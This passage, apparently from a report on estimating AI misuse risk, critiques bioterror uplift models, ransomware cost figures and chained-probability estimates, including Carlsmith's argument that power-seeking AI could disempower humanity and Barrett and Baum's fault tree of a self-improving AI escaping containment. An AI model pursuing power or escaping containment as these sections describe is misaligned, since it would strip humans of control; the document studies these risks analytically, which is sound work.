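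The death estimates are less consistent. Righetti reports that expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000, an increase of 12,000. At $8.75 million per death, a value he bases on American government guidance, that comes to $105 billion, which he rounds to $100 billion. But he puts the average toll of an epidemic at 2.5 million deaths, and multiplying that by the 0.9 percentage point increase in probability gives 22,500 deaths, or nearly $200 billion. The figures differ because Righetti reports the medians of his simulations. His range for the toll, from 100,000 to 10 million deaths, is so skewed that the average is well above the median. An expected annual loss should average over the uncertainty, so 12,000 is too low under the model's own assumptions.

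### Which inputs move the result

Of the five inputs that change in the scenario, only the rise from 1% to 11% among STEM graduates comes from the laboratory experiment. Changing that input alone raises the annual probability from 0.16% to 0.47%, about a third of the full increase. The rest depends on Righetti's judgement that the same AI would double the success rate of trained biologists, multiply everyone else's by ten, and make people outside the first group twice as likely to try. These are reasonable guesses, but a laboratory trial of STEM graduates would not test them.

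Even the measured input may be too high, because the participants in the experiment have three months, a working laboratory and a financial reward for success. Righetti estimates elsewhere that only about 32% of the attackers who put in a month of effort would continue for three. If AI helped only those people, the average success rate among STEM graduates would rise by about three points instead of ten, and the scenario's total would fall from 1.14% to about 0.7%.

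The rates of trying affect the frequency more than any other input, and they are also the least certain. For both biologists and STEM graduates, the top of Righetti's 90% range is 100 times the bottom. Among the other inputs, only the death toll has as wide a range. His main text supports the central values partly with the rate of plots against presidents, which it gives as 32 per 400 million person-years, or roughly 0.1 per million. His appendix gives one plot per 400 million person-years, which appears to be right. An adult population of 175 million over nearly 80 years makes about 14 billion person-years, so 32 plots is about 0.002 per million, and the main text's figure is more than 30 times too high.

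The appendix's overall estimate is also much lower, at 0.001 attempts per million people a year, while the main model uses 0.03 for STEM graduates. Reducing the rate by a factor of 30 in all three groups would cut the additional deaths from 12,000 a year to 400, and the cost from about $100 billion to $3.5 billion. Righetti concludes that his scenario meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it wouldn't meet that definition at the appendix's rate.

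It's hard to say which rate is better. At the model's rate of 2.6 attempts a year, there would be about 80 in three decades, all aimed at an epidemic. The database behind the third row of the reference classes lists only 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents other than toxins, for any purpose. Unreported attempts could explain the difference if they are as common as the ricin specialists believe. I'd put more weight on the lower rate until somebody produces evidence of those attempts, and government agencies with access to secret records are the most likely to have it.

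The rate for trained biologists has a different effect because they account for about three-quarters of the risk today but only a fifth in the AI scenario, where STEM graduates account for most of it. If biologists were no more likely to try than STEM graduates, today's risk would fall by two-thirds and the scenario's by only a fifth, so the estimated increase in risk from AI would be 17-fold instead of 7-fold. Six specialists and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the model and, after seeing Righetti's figures, gave broadly similar medians. They disagreed about this input, though, with four arguing that people with technical degrees are less likely to turn to terrorism and two arguing that they are more likely to.

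### When attackers and defenders respond

All these calculations treat the frequency as a fixed number for the analyst to discover. This is often close enough for accidents, but attackers choose whether to try, and their choice depends on what they expect to gain.

Suppose that the records from one successful disclosure at the bank are worth $10,000 to a criminal. An attempt succeeds 2% of the time, so it brings in $200 on average. If it costs $150 in time and tools, the criminal makes a profit. A safeguard that halves the chance of success would reduce the average return to $100, and criminals who work this out would stop trying. The safeguard would then save the whole $400,000 a year in the disclosure row of the bank's table, rather than the $200,000 estimated earlier on the assumption that the 40 attempts would continue.

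Attackers might also switch to another pathway. Each attempt at payment fraud costs the bank an expected $40,000, so if five of the 40 attempts move to payment fraud, the bank loses $200,000 of its saving. If ten move, it loses the entire saving. By the same reasoning, AI could make attempts more frequent without making any single attempt more likely to succeed. If a model reduces the cost of an attempt from $150 to $15, attacking is profitable even when only one attempt in 600 succeeds.

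The frequency in these examples depends on the probability of completion, so an analyst can't change one without changing the other. Jackson and colleagues make a related criticism of some models in the FAIR tradition, which often treat their variables as independent or only weakly correlated.

Terrorists seldom attack for money, but their chances of success also affect how often they try. Righetti doubles the rate of attempts in his scenario because an attack that takes three months and has a 20% chance of success is more tempting than one that takes a year and has a 1% chance. Without that doubling, the scenario's total would be 0.69% instead of 1.14%. Fashion and events also affect how often terrorists attack. Jihadist attacks in Western countries rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen during the 2010s, so an average over earlier decades would have been a poor forecast.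 But the COVID-19 pandemic doesn't seem to have made al-Qaeda or Islamic State more interested in biological weapons, even though it showed how much harm a virus can do.

Defenders respond mainly to losses. After a $4 million theft, the bank would presumably change how its assistant makes payments, and the old frequency and probability would no longer apply. Losses from a new trick therefore tend to cluster while the trick still works and then stop, so an accurate average over several years may not match the rate in any one of them.

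Righetti uses this kind of response to argue that smaller biological attacks are unlikely to kill more than 1,000 people a year on average. That would take more than ten attacks a year with over 100 deaths each, and he expects society to strengthen its defences after the first few. The argument also applies to his own scenario. A 1.05% annual probability would give a 41% chance of at least one epidemic over 50 years if it stayed constant, but governments and AI developers are unlikely to leave their safeguards unchanged for that long. His estimate is more useful for deciding whether to add safeguards now than for predicting how many people will die.

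## Estimating the chance that every step succeeds

After a pathway starts, several steps usually have to succeed before anyone suffers harm, as in the bank's event tree for fraudulent payments. For steps $s_1$, $s_2$ and so on, the product rule gives the probability of completion as:

$$P(\text{all steps}) = P(s_1) \times P(s_2 \mid s_1) \times P(s_3 \mid s_1, s_2) \times \dots$$

The vertical bar means "given". The rule holds for any set of steps, related or not, but only if the analyst estimates each step's chance of success assuming that all the earlier ones succeeded.

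That supposition matters because the attempts that reach a late step aren't a random sample of all attempts. Suppose the bank tests its payment check on 1,000 frauds, of which 800 are crude and 200 are skilful. The check misses 50, all of them skilful, so its miss rate is 5%. In real use, the assistant refuses all the crude attempts, so only the skilful ones reach the check. It misses 25% of those, which is the figure in the event tree. An analyst who used 5% would get $0.2 \times 0.05 \times 0.2 = 0.002$ instead of 0.01, and an expected annual loss of $40,000 instead of $200,000.

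Success at one step can also make the next one harder. A criminal who gets into an account by trying thousands of passwords may set off an alarm, and the bank will then look more closely at any payment from that account.

### Necessary steps, alternatives and choices

The product rule applies when every step is necessary. When there are alternative routes, the calculation depends on whether the attacker can try all of them. If the attacker can try two independent routes, the chance that at least one works is one minus the chance that both fail, which is less than the sum used in the earlier fault tree. But if the bank locks the account after one failure, the attacker has to choose one route, and the chance of success is the average of the routes' probabilities, weighted by how likely the attacker is to choose each. An attacker who knows which route is more likely to work will choose it, so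 the chance of success is that route's probability.

| Situation | Rule | Result for 0.3 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both steps are necessary | $p_1 \times p_2$ | 0.06 |
| Either route is enough, and the attacker can try both | $1 - (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)$ | 0.44 |
| Either route is enough, but the attacker can try only one and picks at random | $(p_1 + p_2)/2$ | 0.25 |
| Either route is enough, but the attacker can try only one and knows the better | the larger of $p_1$ and $p_2$ | 0.30 |

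The same two numbers give results that differ by a factor of seven depending on the situation, so misjudging the situation can distort the estimate more than a moderate error in either number. The situation can also change from the third row to the second if an AI agent makes attempts so cheap and quick that a criminal can try every route before the bank reacts.

### When one capability decides several steps

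If a pathway has ten independent steps, each with a 0.9 chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35. Suppose instead that a single capability decides every step. There is a 0.9 chance that the attacker's AI model is good enough at programming to complete all ten steps, and otherwise it fails at all of them. The chance that all ten succeed is then 0.9. The product rule still holds, because if the first step succeeds, the model must be good enough, so each later step has a conditional probability of 1.

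In most real cases, the steps are neither independent nor fully dependent. Suppose there is a 0.9 chance that the model is good enough, and that a good enough model succeeds at each step with probability 0.98 and an inadequate one with probability 0.18. Each step then has a 0.9 chance of success, and the chance of completing all ten is about 0.74. The chain can never be more likely to succeed than its least likely step, but ten steps with a 0.9 chance each could have any overall chance from 0 to 0.9, so the analyst also needs to know how the steps are related.

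When an attacker has alternative routes, a shared cause instead lowers the chance that at least one works. Ten independent routes with a 0.1 chance each give the attacker a 0.65 chance that at least one works. If all ten depend on the same capability, so that they succeed or fail together, the chance is only 0.1.

Shared causes are likely to be common in AI misuse, since an attacker may use one general-purpose model from the first step to the last. Murray and colleagues take the steps of their cyberattacks from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access. They put the estimates into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which quantities depend on which. Such a network can represent a shared cause, but only where somebody has drawn the arrow. (Frequency and impact can depend on each other too, as can whole pathways,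 but that is a matter for combining the estimates.)

### Errors that lean the same way

A long chain also magnifies any consistent error. Five steps with a probability of 0.8 each give an overall probability of 0.33, and five at 0.6 give 0.08. An analyst who is slightly too pessimistic or optimistic about every step can therefore be wrong about the overall probability by a factor of four, even though no single estimate looks unreasonable.

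Errors in different directions mostly cancel. If each of five steps has a 0.7 chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is 0.17, and an analyst who puts two steps at 0.8, two at 0.6 and one at 0.7 gets 0.16. Imprecise estimates are therefore less of a danger than a habit that pushes every estimate in the same direction, such as a reluctance to go above 0.9. If ten steps each have a 0.99 chance, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.90, but an analyst who writes 0.9 for each will report 0.35.

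### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, thinks that errors of this kind make long chains useless. Arbital's article *Multiple stage fallacy* makes this argument, starting with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage, or at most 2% overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six, and prediction markets put his chance of the nomination at 75%, while Silver's figures for the two remaining stages implied at most 25%.

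Arbital gives several reasons why such totals come out too low. People do not adjust their estimates for later stages enough to reflect success in earlier ones. Even someone who knows that the probabilities should be conditional finds it hard to imagine how different the world would look if Trump had already won four stages. People also prefer middling probabilities, so adding stages can drive the apparent probability of almost anything towards zero, which tempts motivated sceptics to add more. Finally, people leave out alternative routes to the outcome. Silver's sixth stage was a fight at the party convention, but Trump avoided one by winning enough delegates beforehand. Yudkowsky concludes that the method is "doomed" and recommends that nobody use it.

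The Silver case supports only part of this. Trump's victory doesn't show that 2% was too low in August 2015, as Arbital concedes. The gap between 25% and 75% is better evidence, although traders in March knew who Trump's remaining rivals were and how many delegates he had, besides knowing that he had passed four stages. Correcting the last two stages would have raised the forecast only to about 5% (four stages at 50% each, then a 75% chance of completing the rest). To get a high total, Silver would also have needed higher figures for the early stages, where his estimates were conditional on the fewest previous stages.

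The charge also has to be weighed against the opposite error, since vivid detail often makes a conjunction seem more likely than one of its parts, which is impossible. Yudkowsky's *Burdensome Details* describes an experiment in which 68% of subjects ranked a two-part prediction about President Reagan, that he would support unwed mothers and also make a cut, as likelier than one part alone. An expert who hears a fluent story about an AI-assisted attack may similarly overlook how many separate steps have to succeed, and writing them out makes them harder to overlook. Bates's *Dissolving AI Risk* adds that people are bad at judging stacked conditional probabilities by intuition, because a single low value anywhere in the chain makes the overall probability low.

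Both errors occur, so an analyst can't know in advance whether a particular total is too low or too high. If all the steps are necessary, leaving some out of the estimate doesn't make the event itself more likely. An analyst can check each chain for the faults that Arbital describes, and a well-known argument about AI can be checked this way.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the chance that AI systems permanently take power from humanity by 2070. Carlsmith considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as research or strategy, and that plan with an understanding of what power would let them do. He loosely defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. Each probability in the table is conditional on the earlier premises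 being true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in such ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
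| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the total to 5% and treats it as a rough estimate. His low and high values for the premises give totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that raised the total to more than 10%. The note doesn't specify how much of the increase came from each premise, but raising just premises 3 and 5 from 40% to 57% each would double the total.

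Carlsmith knew about the multiple-stage objection and tried to answer it. He argues that premise 4 becomes much more likely once premises 2 and 3 hold, because developers would then probably be building systems that are dangerous but tempting to deploy. He still gives it only 65%, partly because he expects smaller failures to give warning first, so the premise also requires people to respond badly to those warnings. He accepts that his overall figure is a lower bound because it leaves out other routes. For example, someone might build such a system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

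He also rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He chose these figures to be consistent with the longer version, so the agreement is weaker support than an independent estimate would be. The two versions are still slightly inconsistent, because the shorter one drops the requirement of strong incentives and so should have the higher total, but before rounding it comes to 4.6% and the longer one to 5.1%. The difference is far smaller than his uncertainty.

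Middling values are harder to rule out. Carlsmith gives four of the six premises probabilities between 40% and 65%, where someone who was unsure might put them, but he gives a reason for each. For premise 5, he points out that $1 trillion of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina but still very far from the disempowerment of humanity.

### What the reviewers' figures show

Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, gives 85%, 95% and 95% for the three-premise version, which multiply to 77%. He thinks even this is too low, partly because of the multiple-stage fallacy. But he attributes the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and his own 77% to disagreement about AI, and the figures support this, since both used the same three premises.

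Soares and Carlsmith disagree about whether dangerous abilities would arrive gradually. Soares argues that an AI that gets 90% of the way to designing working nanomachines doesn't get 90% of their effect, so the step from harmless to overwhelming could be sudden. Carlsmith replies that the first aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet and improved from there. If Soares is right, there may be few useful warnings between the first serious failure and the loss of control. Premises 4 and 5 would then both become more likely for the same reason, and an analyst who estimated them separately could easily miss this shared cause.

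Other reviewers also estimated a probability for each of the six premises, including David Thorstad, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Christian Tarsney, Ben Levinstein, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo. In 2023 a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records on forecasting questions, did the same. The table shows the product of each set of estimates, and the last column gives the total that each reported.

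| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product | Reported total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| Superforecasters (medians) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 12% |
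| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |

An estimate with six stages can evidently avoid a low total if the probabilities are high. The lowest total, Thorstad's, comes mainly from his values for premises 3 and 5, not from the number of stages. With Carlsmith's 40% for each of those two, it would be 0.7%. Small differences do compound, though. Kokotajlo's total is more than eight times Carlsmith's, although his figure for each premise is less than two and a half times Carlsmith's.

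In the two largest gaps between a product and a reported total, the total is higher, as Yudkowsky would predict. Kokotajlo, who shared the worry about multiple stages, reported 65%, but his premises multiply to 44%. The superforecasters' median for the whole argument was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the premises. This is weak evidence that the chain is biased. Kokotajlo's total didn't have to follow from his premises and may include other routes, and the median of many people's products need not equal the product of their medians. The error could also be in the direct estimates.

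Reviewers also disagreed about whether catastrophe or survival requires many conditions to hold. The forum entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's chain with a later model by Soares in which any one of several conditions is enough for catastrophe, so survival needs many things to go right. If it needs five, each with a probability of 0.8, the chance of survival is 33% and the risk is 67%. In this model, a preference for middling values would make the risk look too high. The two framings can't both be right about the same steps, so an analyst has to find out which conditions are necessary for each outcome.

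### Barrett and Baum's fault tree

A fault tree can contain both kinds of condition. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, model the danger from a "seed AI" that repeatedly improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. Near the top of their tree is an AND gate with six conditions:

- such self-improvement is possible;
- somebody builds a seed AI;
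- attempts to contain it fail;
- human attempts to make its goals safe fail;
- the AI doesn't make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters it from acting on them.

Barrett and Baum's conjunction is as long as Carlsmith's, but several of its conditions can be met in more than one way. Somebody might build a seed AI by giving a machine general intelligence, by making a program good only at AI research, by partly imitating the human brain or by emulating a whole one. Emulation in turn requires scanning a brain, translating the scan into digital form and then running a simulation. Barrett and Baum also include "other" branches for routes nobody has thought of.

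They assign no probabilities, so their model can't confirm or refute Carlsmith's 5%, but invented numbers show what the extra routes do. Suppose the first three routes have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the three steps of emulation have conditional probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, which makes 0.1 for that route. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - (0.7 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 \times 0.9) \approx 0.55$$

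An analyst who thought only of the first route would have estimated 0.3. But the routes may all depend on the same thing, such as much faster computers, in which case the true figure could still be close to 0.3. Listing more routes corrects one of the faults that Arbital describes, but assuming that they are independent can make the estimate too high.

The tree's result also depends on choosing correctly between "and" and "or" gates, which can be hard. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if the limits on self-improvement fail "or" if containment of the resulting superintelligence fails. They then restate this as the AI improving itself "and" escaping containment. If each safeguard has an independent 0.5 chance of failing, the first version gives a 0.75 chance that containment fails, and the second gives 0.25. The second fits their definition better, because they count as containment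 any measure that stops the AI from gaining a decisive advantage, so one working measure would be enough.

In another part of the tree, Barrett and Baum list four safety measures that developers could build into a seed AI, including safe goals and goals that stay the same as the AI changes. Nobody knows whether one measure would be sufficient or all four are necessary, so they mark the gate "AND/OR?" and suggest giving each possibility a probability. Suppose again that each measure has an independent 0.5 chance of failing. If one working measure is sufficient, safety fails only when all four fail, with a probability of 0.06. If all four are necessary, it fails with a probability of 0.94. An analyst who thought the two possibilities equally likely would report 0.5, which is far from the answer in either case. Reporting both figures alongside the average would show that the result depends mainly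 on how the measures work together, and that research on this question would be more useful than a better estimate for any one measure.

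## Estimating the cost of a completed pathway

The bank's table lists the cost of a disclosure of customer records as $500,000 because the analysts counted only the bank's own losses. Suppose criminals use the records to defraud 1,000 customers of $1,000 each elsewhere, and the bank doesn't compensate them. The disclosure then costs the bank and its customers $1.5 million in total. Either figure can be useful, but the analyst has to decide whose losses to count and do so consistently for every pathway before adding them up.

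The analyst also has to decide when to stop counting losses and which responses to include. Customers may leave or sue years after a firm has repaired its systems. Repairs clearly belong in the impact, but better security bought after an attack is harder to classify because it also prevents future losses. Other firms' spending on protection is a cost of the threat in general, not of any one completed pathway.

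### What a ransomware attack costs

In a ransomware attack, criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand payment to unlock them, often while threatening to publish stolen copies. The losses fall into four kinds, and the cost of each to the victim differs from its cost to society.

| Kind of loss | Cost to the victim | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|
| Ransom | The whole payment | Disputed, since the criminals gain what the victim loses |
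| Lost business | Lost profit | Less, if customers buy the same things elsewhere |
| Recovery | Staff time, consultants, new equipment | About the same |
| Harm to third parties | Only what the victim pays in compensation | All of it |

If an analyst counts everybody's gains and losses equally, a ransom is a transfer, and society loses only the labour and equipment that went into the crime. Murray and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a ransomware group spends at least $100,000 a month. In their scenario for small firms, each group carries out about 13 technically successful attacks a year, spending around $94,000 per success. If the analyst doesn't count a criminal's gain as a benefit, the whole ransom is a loss. Both conventions are defensible, but they give different totals, so the analyst should state which one applies. Ransoms also fund later attacks, but the frequency estimate should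 already include those.

Murray and colleagues estimate that a successful attack on a firm with a turnover of $10 million to $50 million costs $815,000. The expected ransom makes up $165,000 of this, because they assume that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000. The other $650,000 is the average recovery cost in a survey by Sophos, a security company. Sophos asked for a single figure covering repairs, staff time, downtime and lost opportunities, so an analyst can't separate lost business from the cost of recovery. Murray and colleagues don't include harm to third parties.

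The ransom figure depends heavily on whether a reported average is a median or a mean. Sophos reported an average payment of $106,000 for such firms in 2025. Murray and colleagues treat this as a median and multiply it by about five to estimate the mean, using the ratio of the mean demand to the median demand in an earlier survey ($1.7 million to $330,000). If the $106,000 was already a mean, the expected ransom would be $32,000.

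Other published averages differ partly because some are for ransom demands and others for payments. Sophos also asked firms about their most serious attack, which probably raises its figures. Two companies put the share of victims who pay at about 30%, while Sophos found that 56% had paid and got their data back.

One disagreement looks like a labelling mistake. Murray and colleagues cite CrowdStrike, another security company, for an average ransom payment of $2.73 million in 2024, up from $1.82 million in 2023. Elsewhere in the same appendix, they give these figures as Sophos' mean recovery costs for those years. An analyst who took them for ransoms would put the expected ransom at $819,000 and probably count recovery costs twice.

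### Losses beyond the victim

DSIT's *Summary of research on the economic impact of cyber attacks* (2025), from the UK's technology ministry, warns that counting only the victim's immediate costs can understate the harm from an attack. For example, a ransomware attack on one supplier to the National Health Service disrupted more than 10,000 appointments, but the supplier's accounts would show little of the effect on patients. The summary also includes an estimate that data breaches in 2023 led to 437,000 cases of fraud against individuals, at a cost of about £755 million a year.

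An attack on infrastructure can cost society far more than it costs the organisation attacked. In a hypothetical attack that disrupts Britain's railways for a week, Network Rail, which runs the tracks, loses £123 million. Delays cost passengers another £281 million, and the wider economy loses up to £1.4 billion of output. Network Rail bears about 7% of the £1.8 billion total. That total may be somewhat too high, since people can catch up on some of the lost work later, and the passengers' lost time may overlap with the lost output.

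Figures from different studies can also overlap, and DSIT advises against adding up the estimates in its summary. For example, *Rebooting the UK's Cyber Strategy*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, gives a reported cost of £1.9 billion to the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover from a cyberattack in September 2025. It also mentions a government loan guarantee of £1.5 billion and slower economic growth. Adding the guarantee to the company's cost would be a mistake, because a guarantee costs taxpayers its full value only if the borrower defaults and repays nothing. Before adding suppliers' losses, an analyst would have to check whether the £1.9 billion already includes them.

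### Putting a value on deaths

Some completed pathways kill people, and governments usually convert deaths into money using the value of a statistical life. This value is based on how much people will pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their own risk of dying. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,320 to remove a one in 10,000 chance of death, the group would pay $13.2 million to prevent one expected death. The United States Department of Transportation uses $13.2 million for analyses in 2023 prices. At that value, Righetti's estimate of $100 billion a year, which used $8.75 million per death, would be about $150 billion.

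The method works best for small risks spread over many people. Multiplying $13.2 million by the world's 8 billion people gives more than $100 quadrillion, or roughly a thousand years of world output. Nobody could pay that, so the product no longer describes a choice anyone could make. Richer people can pay more for safety, so an analyst who used local incomes would count a death in a poor country as a smaller loss. Injuries need separate values. The value of a death leaves out much of the relatives' grief, and it doesn't reflect the effect on a town or profession of losing many members at once.

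Murray and colleagues avoid the conversion by measuring all harm in their cyber scenarios in dollars of economic damage. They accept that attacks on infrastructure can kill people but assign no dollar value to a life, so deaths affect their totals only if they also cause a financial loss.

Reporting deaths and money separately avoids this omission and shows how much a decision depends on the dollar value assigned to a death. Suppose a hospital group can afford only one of two safeguards for its AI systems. The first would prevent $30 million of financial losses a year, and the second would prevent $5 million of losses and two deaths. At $8.75 million per death, the second is worth $22.5 million, less than the first. At $13.2 million per death, it is worth $31.4 million, more than the first. The ranking changes at $12.5 million per death. Managers couldn't see this from a single total, but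 separate figures let them apply their own value. They still have to weigh lives against money, because they can buy only one safeguard.

Irreversible harms, such as the publication of a private medical file, should also be entered separately from harms that can be repaired, such as damage to a firm's servers. If a harm is permanent, people can't wait for the first case, learn from it and then correct their mistake. This is a reason to set a stricter limit than the expected cost alone would suggest. Separate entries are also easier to compare with laws that set different limits for deaths and damage.

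### When a few losses make up most of the total

The impact in the formula has to be a mean, because only a mean gives the right total when the analyst multiplies it by the number of completed events. For many kinds of loss, the mean is far from a typical case. Suppose that losses from an attack follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Half the losses are below $1 million and 95% are below $20 million. Then

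$$\sigma = \frac{\ln 20}{1.645} \approx 1.82, \qquad \text{mean} = \$1 \text{ million} \times e^{\sigma^2/2} \approx \$5.2 \text{ million}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the logarithms. An analyst who enters the "typical" loss of $1 million understates the expected annual loss fivefold. About 82% of losses are below the mean, and the largest 5% account for 57% of all the money lost.

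A prominent British estimate may have this problem. KPMG's *Economic modelling of sector specific costings of cyber attacks* (2025), written for the government, estimates that a significant attack on a UK business costs £194,729 on average, where "significant" means a successful attack that costs at least £500. The average is a geometric mean, the $n$th root of the product of $n$ losses. KPMG chose it because a few very expensive attacks would raise the ordinary mean above the cost of most attacks. The geometric mean is a sensible way to tell a business what to expect, and it equals the median for a lognormal distribution. But KPMG then scales up its averages to a national total of £14.7 billion a year, and a total requires the ordinary mean. If British losses were as skewed as those in the example, the same number of attacks would cost about £77 billion.

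KPMG's average is higher than the government's own survey figures and most figures from insurance data. The survey can easily miss the few firms with the worst losses, and many firms don't track what an attack costs them. IBM's average is higher than KPMG's, but IBM covers only data breaches and counts a wider range of costs. KPMG relies mostly on American incidents, because American law requires more disclosure, and it calls its results indicative.

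Collecting a few more cases doesn't solve the problem. With the lognormal losses above, 60% of samples of ten contain no loss over $20 million, and these samples average about $2.4 million, less than half the true mean. A single $50 million loss adds $5 million to the average of a sample of ten. The standard deviation of a single loss is about $27 million, so an analyst would need roughly 2,700 independent losses to reduce the standard error of the average to 10% of the mean.

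An analyst can instead fit a distribution to the data or to an expert's estimates, but the mean then depends on the upper tail, where there is the least evidence. With a lognormal distribution, if the expert keeps the median at $1 million but raises the 95th percentile from $20 million to $40 million, the mean rises from about $5 million to about $12 million. The choice of distribution matters even more. A Pareto distribution, in which the chance of exceeding a loss falls as a power of its size, can have the same median of $1 million and 95th percentile of $20 million but an infinite mean. Real losses have some maximum, but the mean then depends on what that maximum is. It is about $9 million if no loss can exceed $1 billion, and about $17 million if the limit is $10 billion.

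The maximum loss depends on whose losses the analyst counts. A bank's owners can't lose more than the bank is worth, so their losses stop at bankruptcy, but depositors and other creditors may continue to lose money. An analyst who counts only the owners' losses therefore leaves out part of the tail of the loss distribution.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their methodology probably understates the total risk when losses have a heavy tail. They ask experts for a central value and a range, but the range expresses uncertainty about the average loss, not the spread of individual losses. They also fit impacts with a distribution that has a fixed maximum. They advise modeling tail risks separately. For the bank, that could mean adding a row for a rare fraud of $100 million with its own frequency, so the board could see how much of the total comes from it.

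### Harms without a clear unit

Some harms are hard to express as the cost of a completed event. Suppose AI-generated voices make people stop trusting phone calls from their banks. If 10 million customers each spend five extra minutes a month checking that a caller is genuine, they lose 10 million hours a year, or $200 million at $20 an hour. That figure leaves out the harm to customers who ignore real warnings, and perhaps most of what people mean by a loss of trust. The loss is also hard to attribute to any single fraud or AI system, because trust depends on everything customers have heard.

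A firm can measure part of the damage to its own reputation by modelling how many customers leave, as Huwyler suggests. But that number may not reflect the harm to customers. Someone who moves to an equally good bank may be hardly worse off, and the figure leaves out a customer who stays but no longer believes anything the bank sends her.

The cost of slow social change is even harder to estimate. If firms hire fewer young people because AI does the simpler work, they may have too few experienced staff fifteen years later, but there is no clear date on which the pathway was completed. People who gain from the change may also reasonably disagree with those who lose about whether it is a harm. The choice of discount rate, which converts future losses into present ones, can largely determine the estimate. A loss of $1 million in 50 years counts as $228,000 today at 3% a year, but only $34,000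 at 7%.

Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method covers diffuse risks, whose effects cascade over time, such as disruption of the labour market. They expect it to work for harmful manipulation, partly because they consider the harm measurable. That seems plausible when manipulation leads to theft, but much less so when it changes how people vote or whom they believe.

An analyst can still list these harms beside the dollar total, describing each one and choosing something observable to track. For trust in the bank's calls, this could be the share of customers who act on a genuine fraud warning. If people can agree on a harm's rough order of magnitude, the analyst can also use the severity bands of Wisakanto and colleagues. The analyst should enter "not estimated" in the dollar column, because a zero would be added to the total as if the harm didn't exist.

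## Separating what the AI system adds from the risk without it

Some of the expected annual loss from a pathway might exist without AI. The bank expects to lose $200,000 a year to fraudulent payments started through its assistant. Suppose telephone staff used to handle these payments, and criminals tricked them out of $150,000 a year. The baseline risk is then $150,000, and the assistant's uplift is $50,000. If the staff had lost $250,000 a year, the uplift would be negative. The bank needs the total expected loss to decide how much to set aside for fraud, and the uplift to decide whether to keep the assistant.

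Analysts express uplift as a difference or as a ratio, and the choice can change how risks rank. AI that triples a $1 million risk adds $2 million, while AI that raises a $1 billion risk by a tenth adds $100 million. Ratios are useful within a single pathway because the ratios for frequency, probability and impact multiply to give the ratio for the risk.

### All AI, or one more model

Suppose criminals without AI would steal $100 million a year from small firms. Three developers offer similar models. Losses rise to $180 million if criminals can use any one of the models, $187 million if they can use two, and $190 million if they can use all three. The uplift from all three is $90 million, but each developer can truthfully say that withdrawing its model would save only $3 million. The three savings add up to $9 million because criminals can switch to another model. The $3 million figure is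 relevant to a developer considering a single release, while the $90 million figure is relevant to a government writing rules for all three developers.

Murray and colleagues estimate the uplift from all AI combined for nine kinds of cyberattack. They compare a world in which AI gives attackers no real help with one in which every attacker has unrestricted access to it. They call the difference "marginal risk", which readers could easily mistake for the effect of one more model. Their calculation depends only on the hardest benchmark tasks that the available AI can solve, so a second model with the same abilities would not change the estimate. That model could still add to the actual risk if it were cheaper, had weaker safeguards or were free to download and modify.

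### Why the baseline becomes harder to observe

When hardly any attackers use AI, recorded losses are a direct measure of the baseline. As attackers adopt it, the records mix the two:

$$\text{observed loss} = B \times [1 + s(u - 1)]$$

Here $B$ is the baseline loss, $s$ is the share of it that comes from attackers who now use AI, and $u$ is the factor by which AI multiplies the losses they cause. If half the attackers (by losses) use AI and it triples the damage they do, the observed loss doubles. The loss would also double if every attacker used AI and AI doubled their damage, or if AI had no effect and the baseline itself doubled. We can't tell these cases apart from the loss figures alone. Once nearly all attackers use AI, almost nobody is left to compare them with. Even before then, the comparison is unreliable because the groups that adopt AI first may be more skilled than the rest.

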